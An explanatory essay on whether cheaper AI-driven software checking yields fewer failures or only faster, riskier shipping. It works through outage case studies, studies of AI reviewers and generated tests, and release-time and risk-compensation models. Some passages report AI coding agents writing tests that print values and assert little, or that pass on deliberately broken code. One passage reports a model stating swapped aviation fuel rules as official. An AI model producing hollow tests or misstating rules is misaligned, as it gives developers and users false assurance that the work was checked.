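# Does cheaper AI checking make software more reliable, or only faster to ship?

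## What would it mean to spend cheaper checking on reliability?

Software assurance, or checking for short, is the work people do to learn whether a program behaves as intended. They test the program, read each other's code, scan it with analysis tools, sometimes prove mathematical statements about it, and often release the program to a few users first and watch what happens. This work is expensive. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that finding and fixing bugs takes almost half of the money spent on a large system over a 25-year life.

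AI systems can now do much of this work, which has made it cheaper. A firm could use the saving to let fewer faults reach its users. It could also ship twice as much software with the same care per item, make changes it would once have thought too dangerous, or shrink its testing budget. In the last three cases, users may see about as many failures as before.

### One change, from writing to release

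A developer edits the code and records the edits as a commit, a labelled bundle that the team can later undo. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to inspect the edits and merge them into the main copy. From time to time, the team packages the main copy as a release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes this as the usual path. For an online service, operators also copy the new version onto the servers.

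In December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large part of the web, was rushing to protect its customers from a newly disclosed security hole in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its firewall copies the body of each web request into memory to inspect it, and engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in the size limit for that copy, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Partway through, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They switched it off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds, and the change triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic served error pages (Cloudflare, 2025).

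**Tests** run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many teams run them automatically each time somebody merges a change, a practice called continuous integration. Tests are very good at catching faults that somebody has foreseen, but can miss others. Cloudflare's engineers had used their off-switch many times, but never on a rule of the type "execute", and that combination failed. Testing every possible input is impractical even for tiny components. In *On the reliability of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered the multiplication instruction of a machine with 27-bit numbers. The machine did about 2^14 multiplications a second, so testing all 2^54 possible ones would have taken some 30,000 years. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence".

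**Human review** means that another developer reads the change before it goes in. A reviewer can notice that a change solves the wrong problem, breaks something next door or will be miserable to maintain, none of which a test catches unless someone wrote a test for it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a measure of the gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of well-known open-source projects review 296 pull requests by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who had written what. About half of the pull requests that had passed the automated tests would not have got in. Review is a noisy instrument, though. The maintainers also saw human-written changes that their projects had in fact merged in the past, and they accepted only 68% of those. (METR's figure of one half already allows for this.)

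**Static analysis** is software that examines code for likely defects without running it, so it can cover branches that no test has reached. It is well suited to bugs like Cloudflare's, in which the code looked up a field in an object that did not exist. Programming languages with strict type checking reject such code. Cloudflare had already rewritten the component in one of them, Rust, and the new version did not fail. General-purpose bug finders did much worse in older measurements. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports that the tool SpotBugs located about 12% of a large set of simple one-line bugs, and at its most sensitive setting it also raised more than 200 million warnings. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) reports that an architect of the commercial analyser Coverity guessed in 2011 that it found less than a fifth of the bugs present. Those numbers predate AI-based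 scanners. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017) has a finding that may hold for longer. The tools caught a subset of the defect types that reviewers caught, while tests caught entirely different ones, so making one kind of checking nearly free does not replace the others.

**Formal verification** is a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets a written specification. A proof covers all inputs at once, so it avoids Dijkstra's 30,000 years of testing. Bernardi and colleagues describe a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that survived design reviews, code reviews and testing. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong, and it often concerns a simplified model of the program. Bernardi and colleagues compare nearly identical four-line programs for the factorial of 30, one in the language Haskell and one in OCaml. The Haskell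 program returns the correct 33-digit number, while the OCaml program returns a wrong one with 18 digits because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and overflow. Both programs would pass a proof that assumes integers can be any size.

**Staged release** puts the new version on a few servers, or in front of a few users, while monitoring software looks for errors, and then expands the release or rolls it back. It is the only check here that uses real traffic, so it can catch faults nobody thought of. The drawback is that some users encounter those faults. It also misses any fault that isn't triggered during the rollout, as Google found in June 2025, when much of its cloud service went down. According to Google's incident report, which Congdon (2025) discusses in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, the faulty code had been rolled out region by region from 29 May without trouble because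 nothing had yet made it run. Two weeks later, a policy update triggered it. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* adds that the update contained blank fields the code could not handle. The code crashed in every region at once. Cloudflare's switch-off had not been staged at all.

A defect that gets past all of this and reaches users is an escaped fault.

### The safety dividend and its four uses

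Suppose checking gets better, or cheap enough that a team can do much more of it, and the team changes nothing else. The resulting fall in failures is the safety dividend. It exists only if the improved or extra checking catches faults that would otherwise have escaped. Bhati (2026) warns in *Beyond Code Generation* that the number of tests is a poor guide to whether this happens, since many tests written by AI agents assert very little.

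The team has four things it can do with the dividend:

1. Keep it, and have fewer failures.
2. Release more often.
3. Make larger or riskier changes, which is one form of risk compensation, the habit of taking more risk once a safeguard has made an activity safer.
4. Spend less on checking, and let the failure rate drift back up.

Most teams will presumably do some of each. To see how much of the dividend survives, take a team that ships 100 changes a month, of which 10% fail. That is 10 failures a month. Better checking halves the failure rate to 5%. If the team still ships 100 changes it will have 5 failures, so the safety dividend is 5 failures a month. The offset is the share of this that the team uses up:

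offset = 1 − (actual fall in failures ÷ expected fall in failures)

| Changes a month | Share that fail | Failures a month | Fall from 10 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 150 | 5% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 5% | 15 | −5 | 200% |

In the last row failures have gone up after checking improved. Any offset above 100% is a backfire.

The same formula applies to the other uses. If the team still makes 100 changes but they are bolder, so that 7.5% fail, it has 7.5 failures and an offset of 50%. If it instead cuts its checking budget until 10% fail again, the offset is 100% and the firm keeps the money it saved.

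When the team only ships more, the offset, meaning the share of the reliability gain lost to extra changes, equals the growth in changes multiplied by the new failure rate and divided by the drop in the rate. The smaller the drop, the fewer extra changes it takes to cancel the gain. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 5%, the multiplier is 5/5, or one, so the team cancels the gain by doubling its changes. If the rate falls only to 8%, the multiplier is 8/2, or four, and 25% more changes are enough. If it falls to 1%, the team would have to ship ten times as many changes.

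### Per change, per month, per user

In the team that ships 200 changes with a 5% failure rate, the head of engineering can correctly say that releases have become twice as reliable, because the failure rate per change has halved. Customer support can also correctly say that nothing has improved, because it still handles ten bad days a month.

Much of the disagreement about software quality arises because the best-known industry measure counts failures per change. DORA, a Google research programme that studies how teams deliver software, tracks the change failure rate, which is the share of releases that need immediate repair or reversal. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Nathen Harvey writes that speed and stability are not trade-offs, since teams that do well on one tend to do well on the other. That may well be true of stability per release. But a team could double its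 releases and halve its change failure rate, improving on both measures, while its users experienced as many failures as before.

Another weakness of the per-change count is that a team decides what counts as one change. If it splits each of the original 100 changes in two, and each half carries half the risk, it ships 200 changes with a 5% failure rate and still has ten failures. The failure rate has halved without any better checking. (Harvey recommends small changes, with good reason, because they are easier to understand and undo.) The definition of a failure can also change. In 2023 DORA narrowed its measure of recovery time to failures caused by software changes, which leaves out a power cut at a data centre. That makes sense for judging a team's releases, but those other outages still affect users.

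Counting failures per month has its own flaw, because a misaligned button and the loss of a quarter of Cloudflare's traffic each count as one. Counting per user partly fixes this. Say that each of our team's ten monthly failures used to hit every user, and that the team now releases in stages and stops each bad change once it has reached 5% of users. There are still ten failures a month, but the average user meets one every two months. Cloudflare has moved toward staged releases since its outages. Its *Code Orange* describes a release process that ran more than 50 times in one week and sends new versions to customers on the free plan first, which deliberately limits how many people are exposed to each mistake. The free customers therefore carry more of the risk, which an average per user would hide.

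### Cheap writing and cheap checking

The arithmetic so far assumes that only checking has improved, but the AI models that test and review code also write it. Monthly failures rise as code becomes cheaper to write and fall as checking becomes cheaper.

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimate that those who adopted the full range of AI coding tools made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. They attribute the difference to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing pull requests. Bhati distinguishes generation throughput, the rate at which candidate changes appear, from delivery throughput, the rate at which trustworthy ones reach users. Checking comes between the two, and *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the new rate-limiting activity.

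This matters for measuring the offset. Suppose cheap writing alone would have taken our team from 100 changes a month to 130, with the old 10% failure rate and so 13 failures. With better checking as well, the rate falls to 5%, and the team ships 200 changes and has 10 failures. Compared with the original 10 failures a month, nothing has improved, so the offset is 100%. Compared with the 13 failures expected without better checking, halving the rate should have cut failures by 6.5 but they fell by 3, so the offset is about 54%. The second figure answers the question, but nobody can observe it directly because it depends on a guess about what the team would have done without better checking.

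Unchecked AI-written code may also fail more often than human-written code, or in different ways. If so, a firm that compares this year's failure rate with its old rate for human-written code will underrate its new checks. A firm that has replaced no checks and simply produced more code may blame better tools for failures that came from the extra volume. An increase in failures after a firm adopts AI therefore doesn't prove that cheaper checking has backfired.

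### Why extra speed isn't waste

A team with an offset of 100% still benefits from cheaper checking. Its users get 200 changes a month instead of 100, with no increase in breakage, and some of those changes are things they have been asking for.

Some changes are repairs. Cloudflare's December 2025 change was meant to close a publicly known security hole, and customers stayed exposed until the fix arrived. The outage began and ended quickly because changes spread quickly across Cloudflare's network. Once engineers reversed the switch-off, the correction reached the whole network in about a minute. Google's engineers found the cause of their failure within ten minutes, but needed about forty minutes to get their off-switch out everywhere.

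It is harder to say how much users value the rest. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025 but no increase in total use, which suggests that much of the extra software had few users. But improvements to a program people already rely on could be worth far more than new apps. The value also depends on who the users are. People who share photos for fun might happily accept 200 changes and ten failures. A hospital that uses a program for the same task every day gets little from the extra 100 changes and would prefer five failures to ten.

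## How far has AI cut the cost of checking software?

By late 2026, an AI model can draft a set of tests in minutes, review a code change for a few cents, and write machine-checked proofs faster than any human specialist could. These savings are large, but most come from producing the checks. Somebody still has to find out whether the checks would detect a fault, and the cost of doing that has fallen more slowly.

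### Tests

An AI model can easily produce a hundred tests, but some won't compile, some will pass on one run and fail on the next, and others will check very little. Firms that generate tests in bulk therefore need to filter out the bad ones.

Meta has described in some detail how it filters generated tests. An early system, TestGen-LLM, showed engineers a test only if it compiled with the program, passed consistently and added coverage, meaning that it ran some line of code that no existing test ran. Tests had to pass consistently because those that fail at random waste people's time. In a trial on Instagram, Bhati recounts, 75% of the generated tests compiled, 57% passed consistently and 25% added coverage.

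Coverage is a weak filter, because a test can run a line of code without checking what the line did. Meta's next system, ACH, required each test to catch a planted bug. It started from a description of a concern, such as an old privacy bug. An AI model wrote a version of the code with a similar bug, and a second prompt was used to check that the altered version behaved differently, since no test can catch a change that has no effect. The model then wrote a test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered code. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports that ACH was run on 10,795 classes (units of code) in late 2024 and produced 571 tests, about one for every 19 classes. A coverage filter would have discarded 277 of those tests because they added no coverage. In two trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed.

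TestGen-LLM and ACH guard against faults introduced later. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, in use since September 2025, that looks for faults in the change at hand. It runs overnight on spare computers and examines only changes that look risky. A model infers what the engineer intended and how the change might go wrong, then writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. A failing test may indicate a bug or a deliberate change in behaviour. Automated assessors cut the number of cases people had to review by about 70%. Over roughly six weeks, the team asked 41 engineers whether a flagged change was intended. Eight of the changes were bugs, and Meta judged that four of those would have caused serious failures. The other 33 were false alarms that each took a few minutes to dismiss. Four serious bugs is a lot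 to find through 41 short conversations, though human review or a staged release might have caught some of the eight anyway.

Teams without such filters get whatever tests their coding agent writes. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six leading models of 2025 handled the same 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. Most of the models wrote plenty of test files, but the files contained many more statements that print a value than assertions, which fail when a value is wrong. On the bugs it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions. The prints help the agent see what the program is doing, but they won't fail if someone later breaks it.

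The extra tests did not help the agents much either. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 of the 500 bugs when it had no instruction to do so. When the researchers told it to write tests, it did so for 478, produced about 20% more output and solved 359 bugs, the same number as before. Kimi K2 Thinking, told to write none, read about half as much text and solved 13 fewer bugs, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers ran each setup only once, and newer models may use their tests better.

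A test can also look thorough and still miss an obvious fault. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the researchers planted a fault by replacing an entire mail-handling function with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test for the case in which the program has already seen all the messages, where the correct answer is zero, so the test passed on the broken code. A test with some unread mail would have failed.

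Generated tests do much better when the model is told which bug to target. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 20 of 29 real bugs in Python projects, while the projects' own tests caught 5. The comparison is uneven because the AI was given the bug description and the fix, while the people who wrote the older tests were not targeting those bugs. Still, the result suggests that having a model write a test after each bug fix is an inexpensive way to keep the same bug from returning unnoticed.

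### Review

An AI review of a small change can cost less than a cent. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written patches for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Two of the researchers work for a company whose product has an AI review every change. All 90 patches had passed the project's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each model has an effort setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

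| Reviewer and effort | Cost per review | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, low | $0.002 | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku, high | $0.008 | 51% | 11% |
| Sonnet, high | $0.047 | 49% | 9% |
| Opus, low | $0.044 | 67% | 6% |
| Opus, medium | $0.095 | 47% | 6% |
| Opus, high | $0.120 | 45% | 6% |

At $100 an hour, 12 cents buys about four seconds of a developer's time, so price is hardly an obstacle. But even the best reviewer let through almost half of the wrong patches. Such a reviewer is still useful. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, about the rate for Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, Opus at high effort cuts the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%. This is close to the halving in the earlier example of a team with 100 changes a month. By the same arithmetic, a team that responded by merging 90% more patches would accept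 as many wrong ones as before.

The acceptance rates may make the reviewers look worse than they were. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a Claude model judged that the bug report didn't ask for the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting those patches may have been reasonable. Opus's memory of Django may also have affected the results. Django's history is public, and Opus could reproduce two-thirds of the new lines in the official fixes from the bug reports alone. The acceptance rate for wrong patches was nonetheless higher in reviews where Opus relied on its memory (71%) than in the other reviews (46%), perhaps because those patches were harder to judge. Opus would have no such memory of a private codebase, and it is hard to guess whether its reviews there would be better or worse.

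Heavier reviews cost far more. In March 2026 Anthropic launched a service that sends a team of agents to examine each pull request. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* reported that a review typically cost $15 to $25 and took 20 minutes. At that price, a firm with 1,000 pull requests a month would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a month. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says the company built the service because its code output per engineer had tripled in a year and review had become the bottleneck. According to a summary on daily.dev, the share of Anthropic's own pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These figures come from the seller, and the 1% figure may leave out bad findings that engineers ignored without marking.

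Field studies tend to measure time and comments, which are easier to count than defects. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, ran its own AI reviewer for a year in more than 1,900 repositories. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that the median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8% and that people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. According to ZenML's *AI-Driven Code Review Agent Reduces PR Cycle Time by 30.8%* (2026), developers changed their code in response to 38.7% of the AI's comments, so it was finding things they thought worth fixing. But people may have commented less because the AI had already raised the same points, or because they were reviewing less carefully.

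*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at one company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 pull requests had more than tripled from their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half. AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. People read about as carefully as before, but they covered a smaller share of the work.

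Human review has also become sparser in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts human review comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate for AI-assisted changes was 36% of its early-2024 level, and the rate for changes with no sign of AI use was 46%.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't. Of those asked how their own reviewing had changed, 71% said it had moved towards design and intent, and 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. Review also takes up the author's time. At Google, according to Bhati, the author of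 an average change spends about an hour actively working on it between sending it for review and submitting it.

### Security flaws

Older bug finders produced so many warnings that much of the work of using them was sorting the real ones from the rest. AI can do some of that sorting, as Meta's assessors did for failing tests. Automatic checks are also becoming normal. In 2026 GitHub extended its automatic security scans to changes written by other companies' coding agents. The scans look for dangerous code patterns, libraries with known vulnerabilities and passwords left in the code. Bhati reports GitHub's claim that the earlier version, which covered only its own agent, had stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. That is the vendor's own count, and some of those problems might never have hurt anyone.

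AI makes checking cheaper for attackers too. Nobody is trying to trigger most faults, such as an accounting program adding up one particular invoice wrongly, so if cheaper checking removes half of them, users should see roughly half as many. But the danger of a security hole depends on how hard other people look for it. Suppose that finding a certain kind of hole used to take a skilled person two weeks and now takes an hour of computer time. A firm that scans its product only as often as before has become less secure, even if its code hasn't changed, because searches that were once too expensive are now worthwhile for attackers.

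Defenders do have some advantages. They can read their own source code, scan it before release, and remove a hole for everyone by fixing it once. But attackers need only one hole that the defenders missed, and they can study a published fix to find the hole it repairs, then attack customers who have not installed it. The balance will differ between products, but keeping security constant now takes more checking than it used to, which makes the offset harder to interpret. A firm might spend its whole saving on extra scans, ship no faster, and still suffer as many break-ins as before. Its offset would look like 100% compared with last year's break-ins, but could be close to zero compared with the break-ins this year's attackers would have achieved against last year's defences.

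### Proof

Of the ways to check software, formal proof has had the largest fall in cost. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small component called the kernel checks every step. An AI model can therefore make wrong guesses and try again, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof. Once the kernel accepts a proof, nobody needs to read it or trust the model, but people still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the specification.

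In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. It had stayed on the fringe, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, because for most systems the proofs cost more than the bugs. His example was seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. As of 2009, proving it correct had taken 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code, and 200,000 lines of proof. Models were getting good at writing proofs, and he expected them to do it without expert guidance within a few years.

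The best-documented test so far came the following summer. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing five AI agents for five weeks using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The agents produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean, most of it number theory, along with a verified compiler and a small processor design that he submitted for manufacture. No human reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey measured activity over the last 4.86 days, when the agents wrote 28 million tokens (word fragments) and added 56,951 lines of Lean, and he spent 37 hours and 21 minutes on the work.

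That is about 1,500 lines for each hour of Hickey's time. The seL4 team managed five or six lines an hour, if a person-year is 1,800 hours. The gap is more than two hundredfold, which would be startling even if most of it were illusory, and some of it surely is. Lines are a poor measure because an AI's proofs can be long-winded. Much of Hickey's project formalised mathematics that was already known, a different task from proving things about an operating system written in C. Hickey is also a specialist who had worked on proof systems for years.

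Hickey's project gives less evidence about what a verified program costs compared with an unverified one. He gives no dollar cost per theorem, because subscriptions don't charge per request. The team published a ratio for the overhead of verification internally, but withdrew it the same day when a repeat run changed it by a factor of 52. One of the three runs gave a ratio between 10 and 100, a range the original claim had ruled out. Proof also covered only part of the processor. In the version Hickey first submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from proved designs, and the agents wrote the others in an ordinary hardware language.

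Kleppmann looks right about the cost of writing proofs, at least for an expert, and sooner than he expected. But this doesn't show that verification has become mainstream, because Hickey started from empty repositories and could choose what to prove. A company with a fifteen-year-old billing system that nobody has fully described has no complete specification to prove the code against.

### Saying what the software should do

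Suppose a developer wants a verified sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, and the proof checker will accept the proof. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input. Most people would spot this gap, but gaps are harder to find in the specification for a payroll system with forty exceptions, and the people who know the exceptions may never have written them down.

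Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. He still thought the change worthwhile, since specifications are far quicker to write than proofs and AI could help translate between formal and ordinary language. Hickey's method still leaves a person with considerable work. He first writes the objective in prose, and the agents check it for inconsistencies and missing cases. They then interview him, treat his answers as the authoritative record of what he wants, and settle the criteria for success before building starts. For each finished theorem, the agents also write a simpler version, and the kernel checks that it follows from the full one. Hickey can read the simpler version to see whether he got what he asked for.

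Tests run into the same problem. An assertion needs an expected value, and if the model derives it from the code, the assertion will match whatever the code does, including its bugs. Meta's overnight system has to guess the engineer's intention from the code, the title and a short summary, and most of the 41 questions it sent to engineers were about changes that were not bugs.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the same model

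If one reviewer misses 20% of faults and a second reviewer also misses 20%, the pair should miss only 4%, provided that their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. In general, two checkers that each miss a share *p* will both miss

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* at 20% and *r* at one half, the pair misses 12%, three times as much as two independent reviewers would.

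Asking the same model again is probably close to the worst way to get a second check. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, each repeat reached the same verdict as the original. Related models didn't help much on some patches either. The researchers had wrongly left three patches, at least two of them faulty, out of the main sample. When they had all three models review these patches at all three effort settings, all 27 reviews accepted the patch.

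The same weakness can spoil tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) reports that Qwen-3.5-35B, a fairly small model, solved about 61% of a set of software bugs unaided, 57% with tests it had written itself, and 65% with tests written by GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 is also a stronger model, so independence can't explain the whole difference. GPT-5.6 improved with its own tests too, from 81.5% to 85.7% on one benchmark, so a capable model can evidently catch some of its own mistakes. On a harder benchmark, though, its own tests added less than one point, while the benchmark's official tests added almost twelve.

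Zietsman (2026) looked for faults that an AI author and an AI reviewer would both miss. He planted bugs in short Python functions and asked models to review them without telling them what the code was for. Claude found all five textbook mistakes every time, including an off-by-one error and a leap-year slip. It did worse on bugs that break a professional convention. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed this in all five attempts and gave the swapped values as the official rules. OpenAI's Codex also missed it every time, but Google's Gemini caught it every time, so a model from another company can help. However, all four reviewers missed a bug in every attempt when the code broke a medical coding rule that forbids listing the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis.

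The experiments were tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to make his point. An accident in an early run may be more informative than the results. Comments in the code stated the conventions, so the reviewer could compare the code with the comments, and Zietsman had to remove the conventions before the model would fail. He also wrote an executable test for each bug. The tests caught every bug, including the one about diagnosis codes, but he had planted the bugs and knew which rules to write down.

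## What does economic theory predict a firm will do with the saving?

Models of what a firm does with such a saving make different predictions. In a standard model from 1980, better testing leads a cost-minimising firm to release sooner and with fewer faults. In a 2024 model of AI laboratories, better safety work can leave the risk of disaster unchanged, or even raise it.

### When to stop testing

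The first days of testing turn up faults by the handful, and later days may find one or none. In 1980 Kazu Okumoto and Amrit Goel worked out when a firm that wants to minimise its costs should stop testing and release. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate their model, which needs five numbers:

- a, the faults in the program when testing starts
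- b, the share of the remaining faults that a day of testing finds
- c1, the cost of fixing a fault during testing
- c2, the cost to the firm of a fault that escapes
- c3, the cost of one more day of testing, including whatever the firm loses by releasing a day later

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults and each day of testing finds 5% of those that remain. A fault costs $500 to fix during testing and $5,500 after release, so catching it early saves $5,000. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) says that late fixes usually cost about ten times as much as early ones. Each day of testing, including the delay, costs $5,000.

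On the first day the team finds about five faults and saves $25,000 for its $5,000, so it should carry on. It should stop when a day finds only one fault, because that day merely pays for itself. With 5% found per day, this happens when 20 faults are left. In symbols, the firm stops when b × (faults left) × (c2 − c1) = c3, which gives

faults left = c3 / (b(c2 − c1))

After T days of testing, the expected number of faults left is a × e^(−bT), where e is about 2.718. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for T gives the best release day:

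T = (1/b) × ln(ab(c2 − c1) / c3)

Here that is ln(5)/0.05, or 32 days. (This assumes that the program stays in use long enough for every remaining fault to surface. If c3 is so high that even the first day doesn't pay, the firm should not test at all.)

If AI tools double b, so that a day of testing finds 10% of the remaining faults, the firm stops after 23 days with 10 faults left. Users get a better product nine days sooner, but the firm has used up part of the safety dividend. If it had tested for the full 32 days with the new tools, only 4 faults would have escaped. The full dividend was therefore 16 fewer faults, and users got 10 of that reduction, an offset of about 38%.

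The firm's rivals can buy the same tools. If faster rivals double the cost of a day's delay, the firm will stop checking when it finds only two faults in a day, which again leaves 20 in the software.

| | b | c3 | c2 − c1 | Release day | Faults left | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 0.05 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 32 | 20 | |
| Better tools | 0.10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 23 | 10 | 38% |
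| Better tools, dearer delay | 0.10 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 16 | 20 | 100% |
| Better tools, dearer delay, dearer failure | 0.10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 23 | 10 | 38% |

In the third row, the firm uses the whole gain to release sooner. If the cost of delay tripled instead, the firm would release on day 12 with 30 faults, which would be a backfire.

Those figures are faults per release. To count faults per year, suppose the team starts testing a new release as soon as the last one ships, and each release brings 100 new faults. Then about 230 faults escape each year with the old tools and 160 with the better ones. If delay costs more, about 450 escape, nearly twice the original number, although each release is as good as before. Real teams also need time to write the next release, so the increase would be smaller.

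The model is crude. Huang and Lyu list its usual assumptions, which include that every repair works and adds no new fault. AI-written repairs can violate that assumption. But old project data do show the basic pattern, in which testing finds many faults and leaves some behind. One of their two data sets covers a database application of 1.3 million lines, where testers removed 328 faults in 19 weeks and the total eventually reached 358. The other covers a command-and-control system, where testers removed 136 faults in 21 weeks and the total reached 188 after three and a half years.

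### Other savings, other answers

AI might write better code instead of doubling b. Suppose the program then starts with 50 faults rather than 100. The formula for faults left does not contain a, so the firm still releases with 20 faults, but on day 18. All of the improvement goes to speed. If AI writes sloppy code and the program starts with 200 faults, the firm tests for 46 days and also ships with 20. This result requires the firm to know roughly how many faults remain, which is hard.

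Suppose instead that AI makes testing cheaper but not faster. If $2,000 of the daily $5,000 paid for testers and the rest was the cost of delay, free testing would cut c3 to $3,000. The firm would then test for longer, 42 days, but the cost of delay would still lead it to stop with 12 faults left.

Staged release and quick reversal lower c2, the extra cost of a late fault, by limiting the damage from each escaped fault. If they halve c2 to $2,500, the firm stops after 18 days with 40 faults left. Those 40 faults cost as much as 20 did at $5,000 each, so the extra faults cancel the entire gain. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) reached a related result for patches in *Sell First, Fix Later*. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand or a million people install it, so a vendor with a large market has good reason to ship early with more bugs and fix them later.

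A firm in a great hurry can instead test for longer. If a day's delay costs $20,000, the firm with the old tools tests for only four or five days and ships 80 faults. With b doubled, more testing is worth the delay, and the firm tests for nine days and ships 40. Keeping the old schedule would have left 64 faults, so the fall in faults is larger than the safety dividend and the offset is negative.

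### A model in which safety work backfires

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell set out a model of risk compensation in an AI laboratory. The lab chooses C, which stands for how capable a system it builds and how widely it deploys it. S is the amount of safety work people have done. With probability e^(−C/S) there is no catastrophe, and the lab gets C + k, where k is the value of carrying on with no AI at all. A catastrophe is worth zero. So

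expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

For a software firm, C could be how fast and boldly it ships, S the quality of its checking, and k the value of the business it would keep if it shipped nothing new. A "catastrophe" would then be a failure that destroys the business, so the model suits a payments company better than a photo app.

A small increase in C raises the prize at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The firm does best when these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the firm does best by taking no risk.

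When k is zero, C equals S, so extra boldness fully offsets any improvement in safety and the chance of survival stays at e^(−1), or about 37%.

When k is 1, the result is worse. When safety work S doubles from 2 to 4, the firm triples its boldness C from 1 to 3, and its chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%. Had it kept C at 1, that chance would have risen to 78%, so the bolder choice offsets about 178% of the potential gain. The choice is still rational, because the larger prize outweighs the added danger and raises the firm's expected value from 1.21 to 1.89.

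Having more to lose makes the backfire worse because it keeps a firm from taking risks until checking is good enough. For example, a bank with a thirty-year-old payments system may be afraid to rewrite it while checking is poor, so it has no failed rewrites. Once checking is good enough, the bank begins, and some rewrites go wrong. A company that will close next month unless it ships something is in the opposite position, with a negative k. It was already taking enormous risks, and better checking raises its chance of survival (from 22% to 29% if k is −1 and S again goes from 2 to 4).

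### Why the models disagree

The two models differ on which firms benefit most from an improvement. In the release-time model, doubling b halves the time needed to reach any given quality. A firm willing to ship 50 faults saves 7 days, while one that wants only 10 saves 23 days. Better tools make reliability cheaper, so the firm chooses to make its software more reliable.

In Trammell's model, doubling S doubles how bold a firm can be (C) at any given chance of survival. A careful firm that insists on a 90% chance can raise C from about 0.2 to 0.4, and a reckless one that accepts 37% can go from 2 to 4. The improvement lowers the risk at any given level of boldness, and the firm responds by being bolder.

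The models also differ in how much a firm can gain from taking risks. Okumoto and Goel's firm has one finished program and can only choose the day it ships. Trammell's firm can always attempt something bigger, and each extra unit of C is worth as much as the last.

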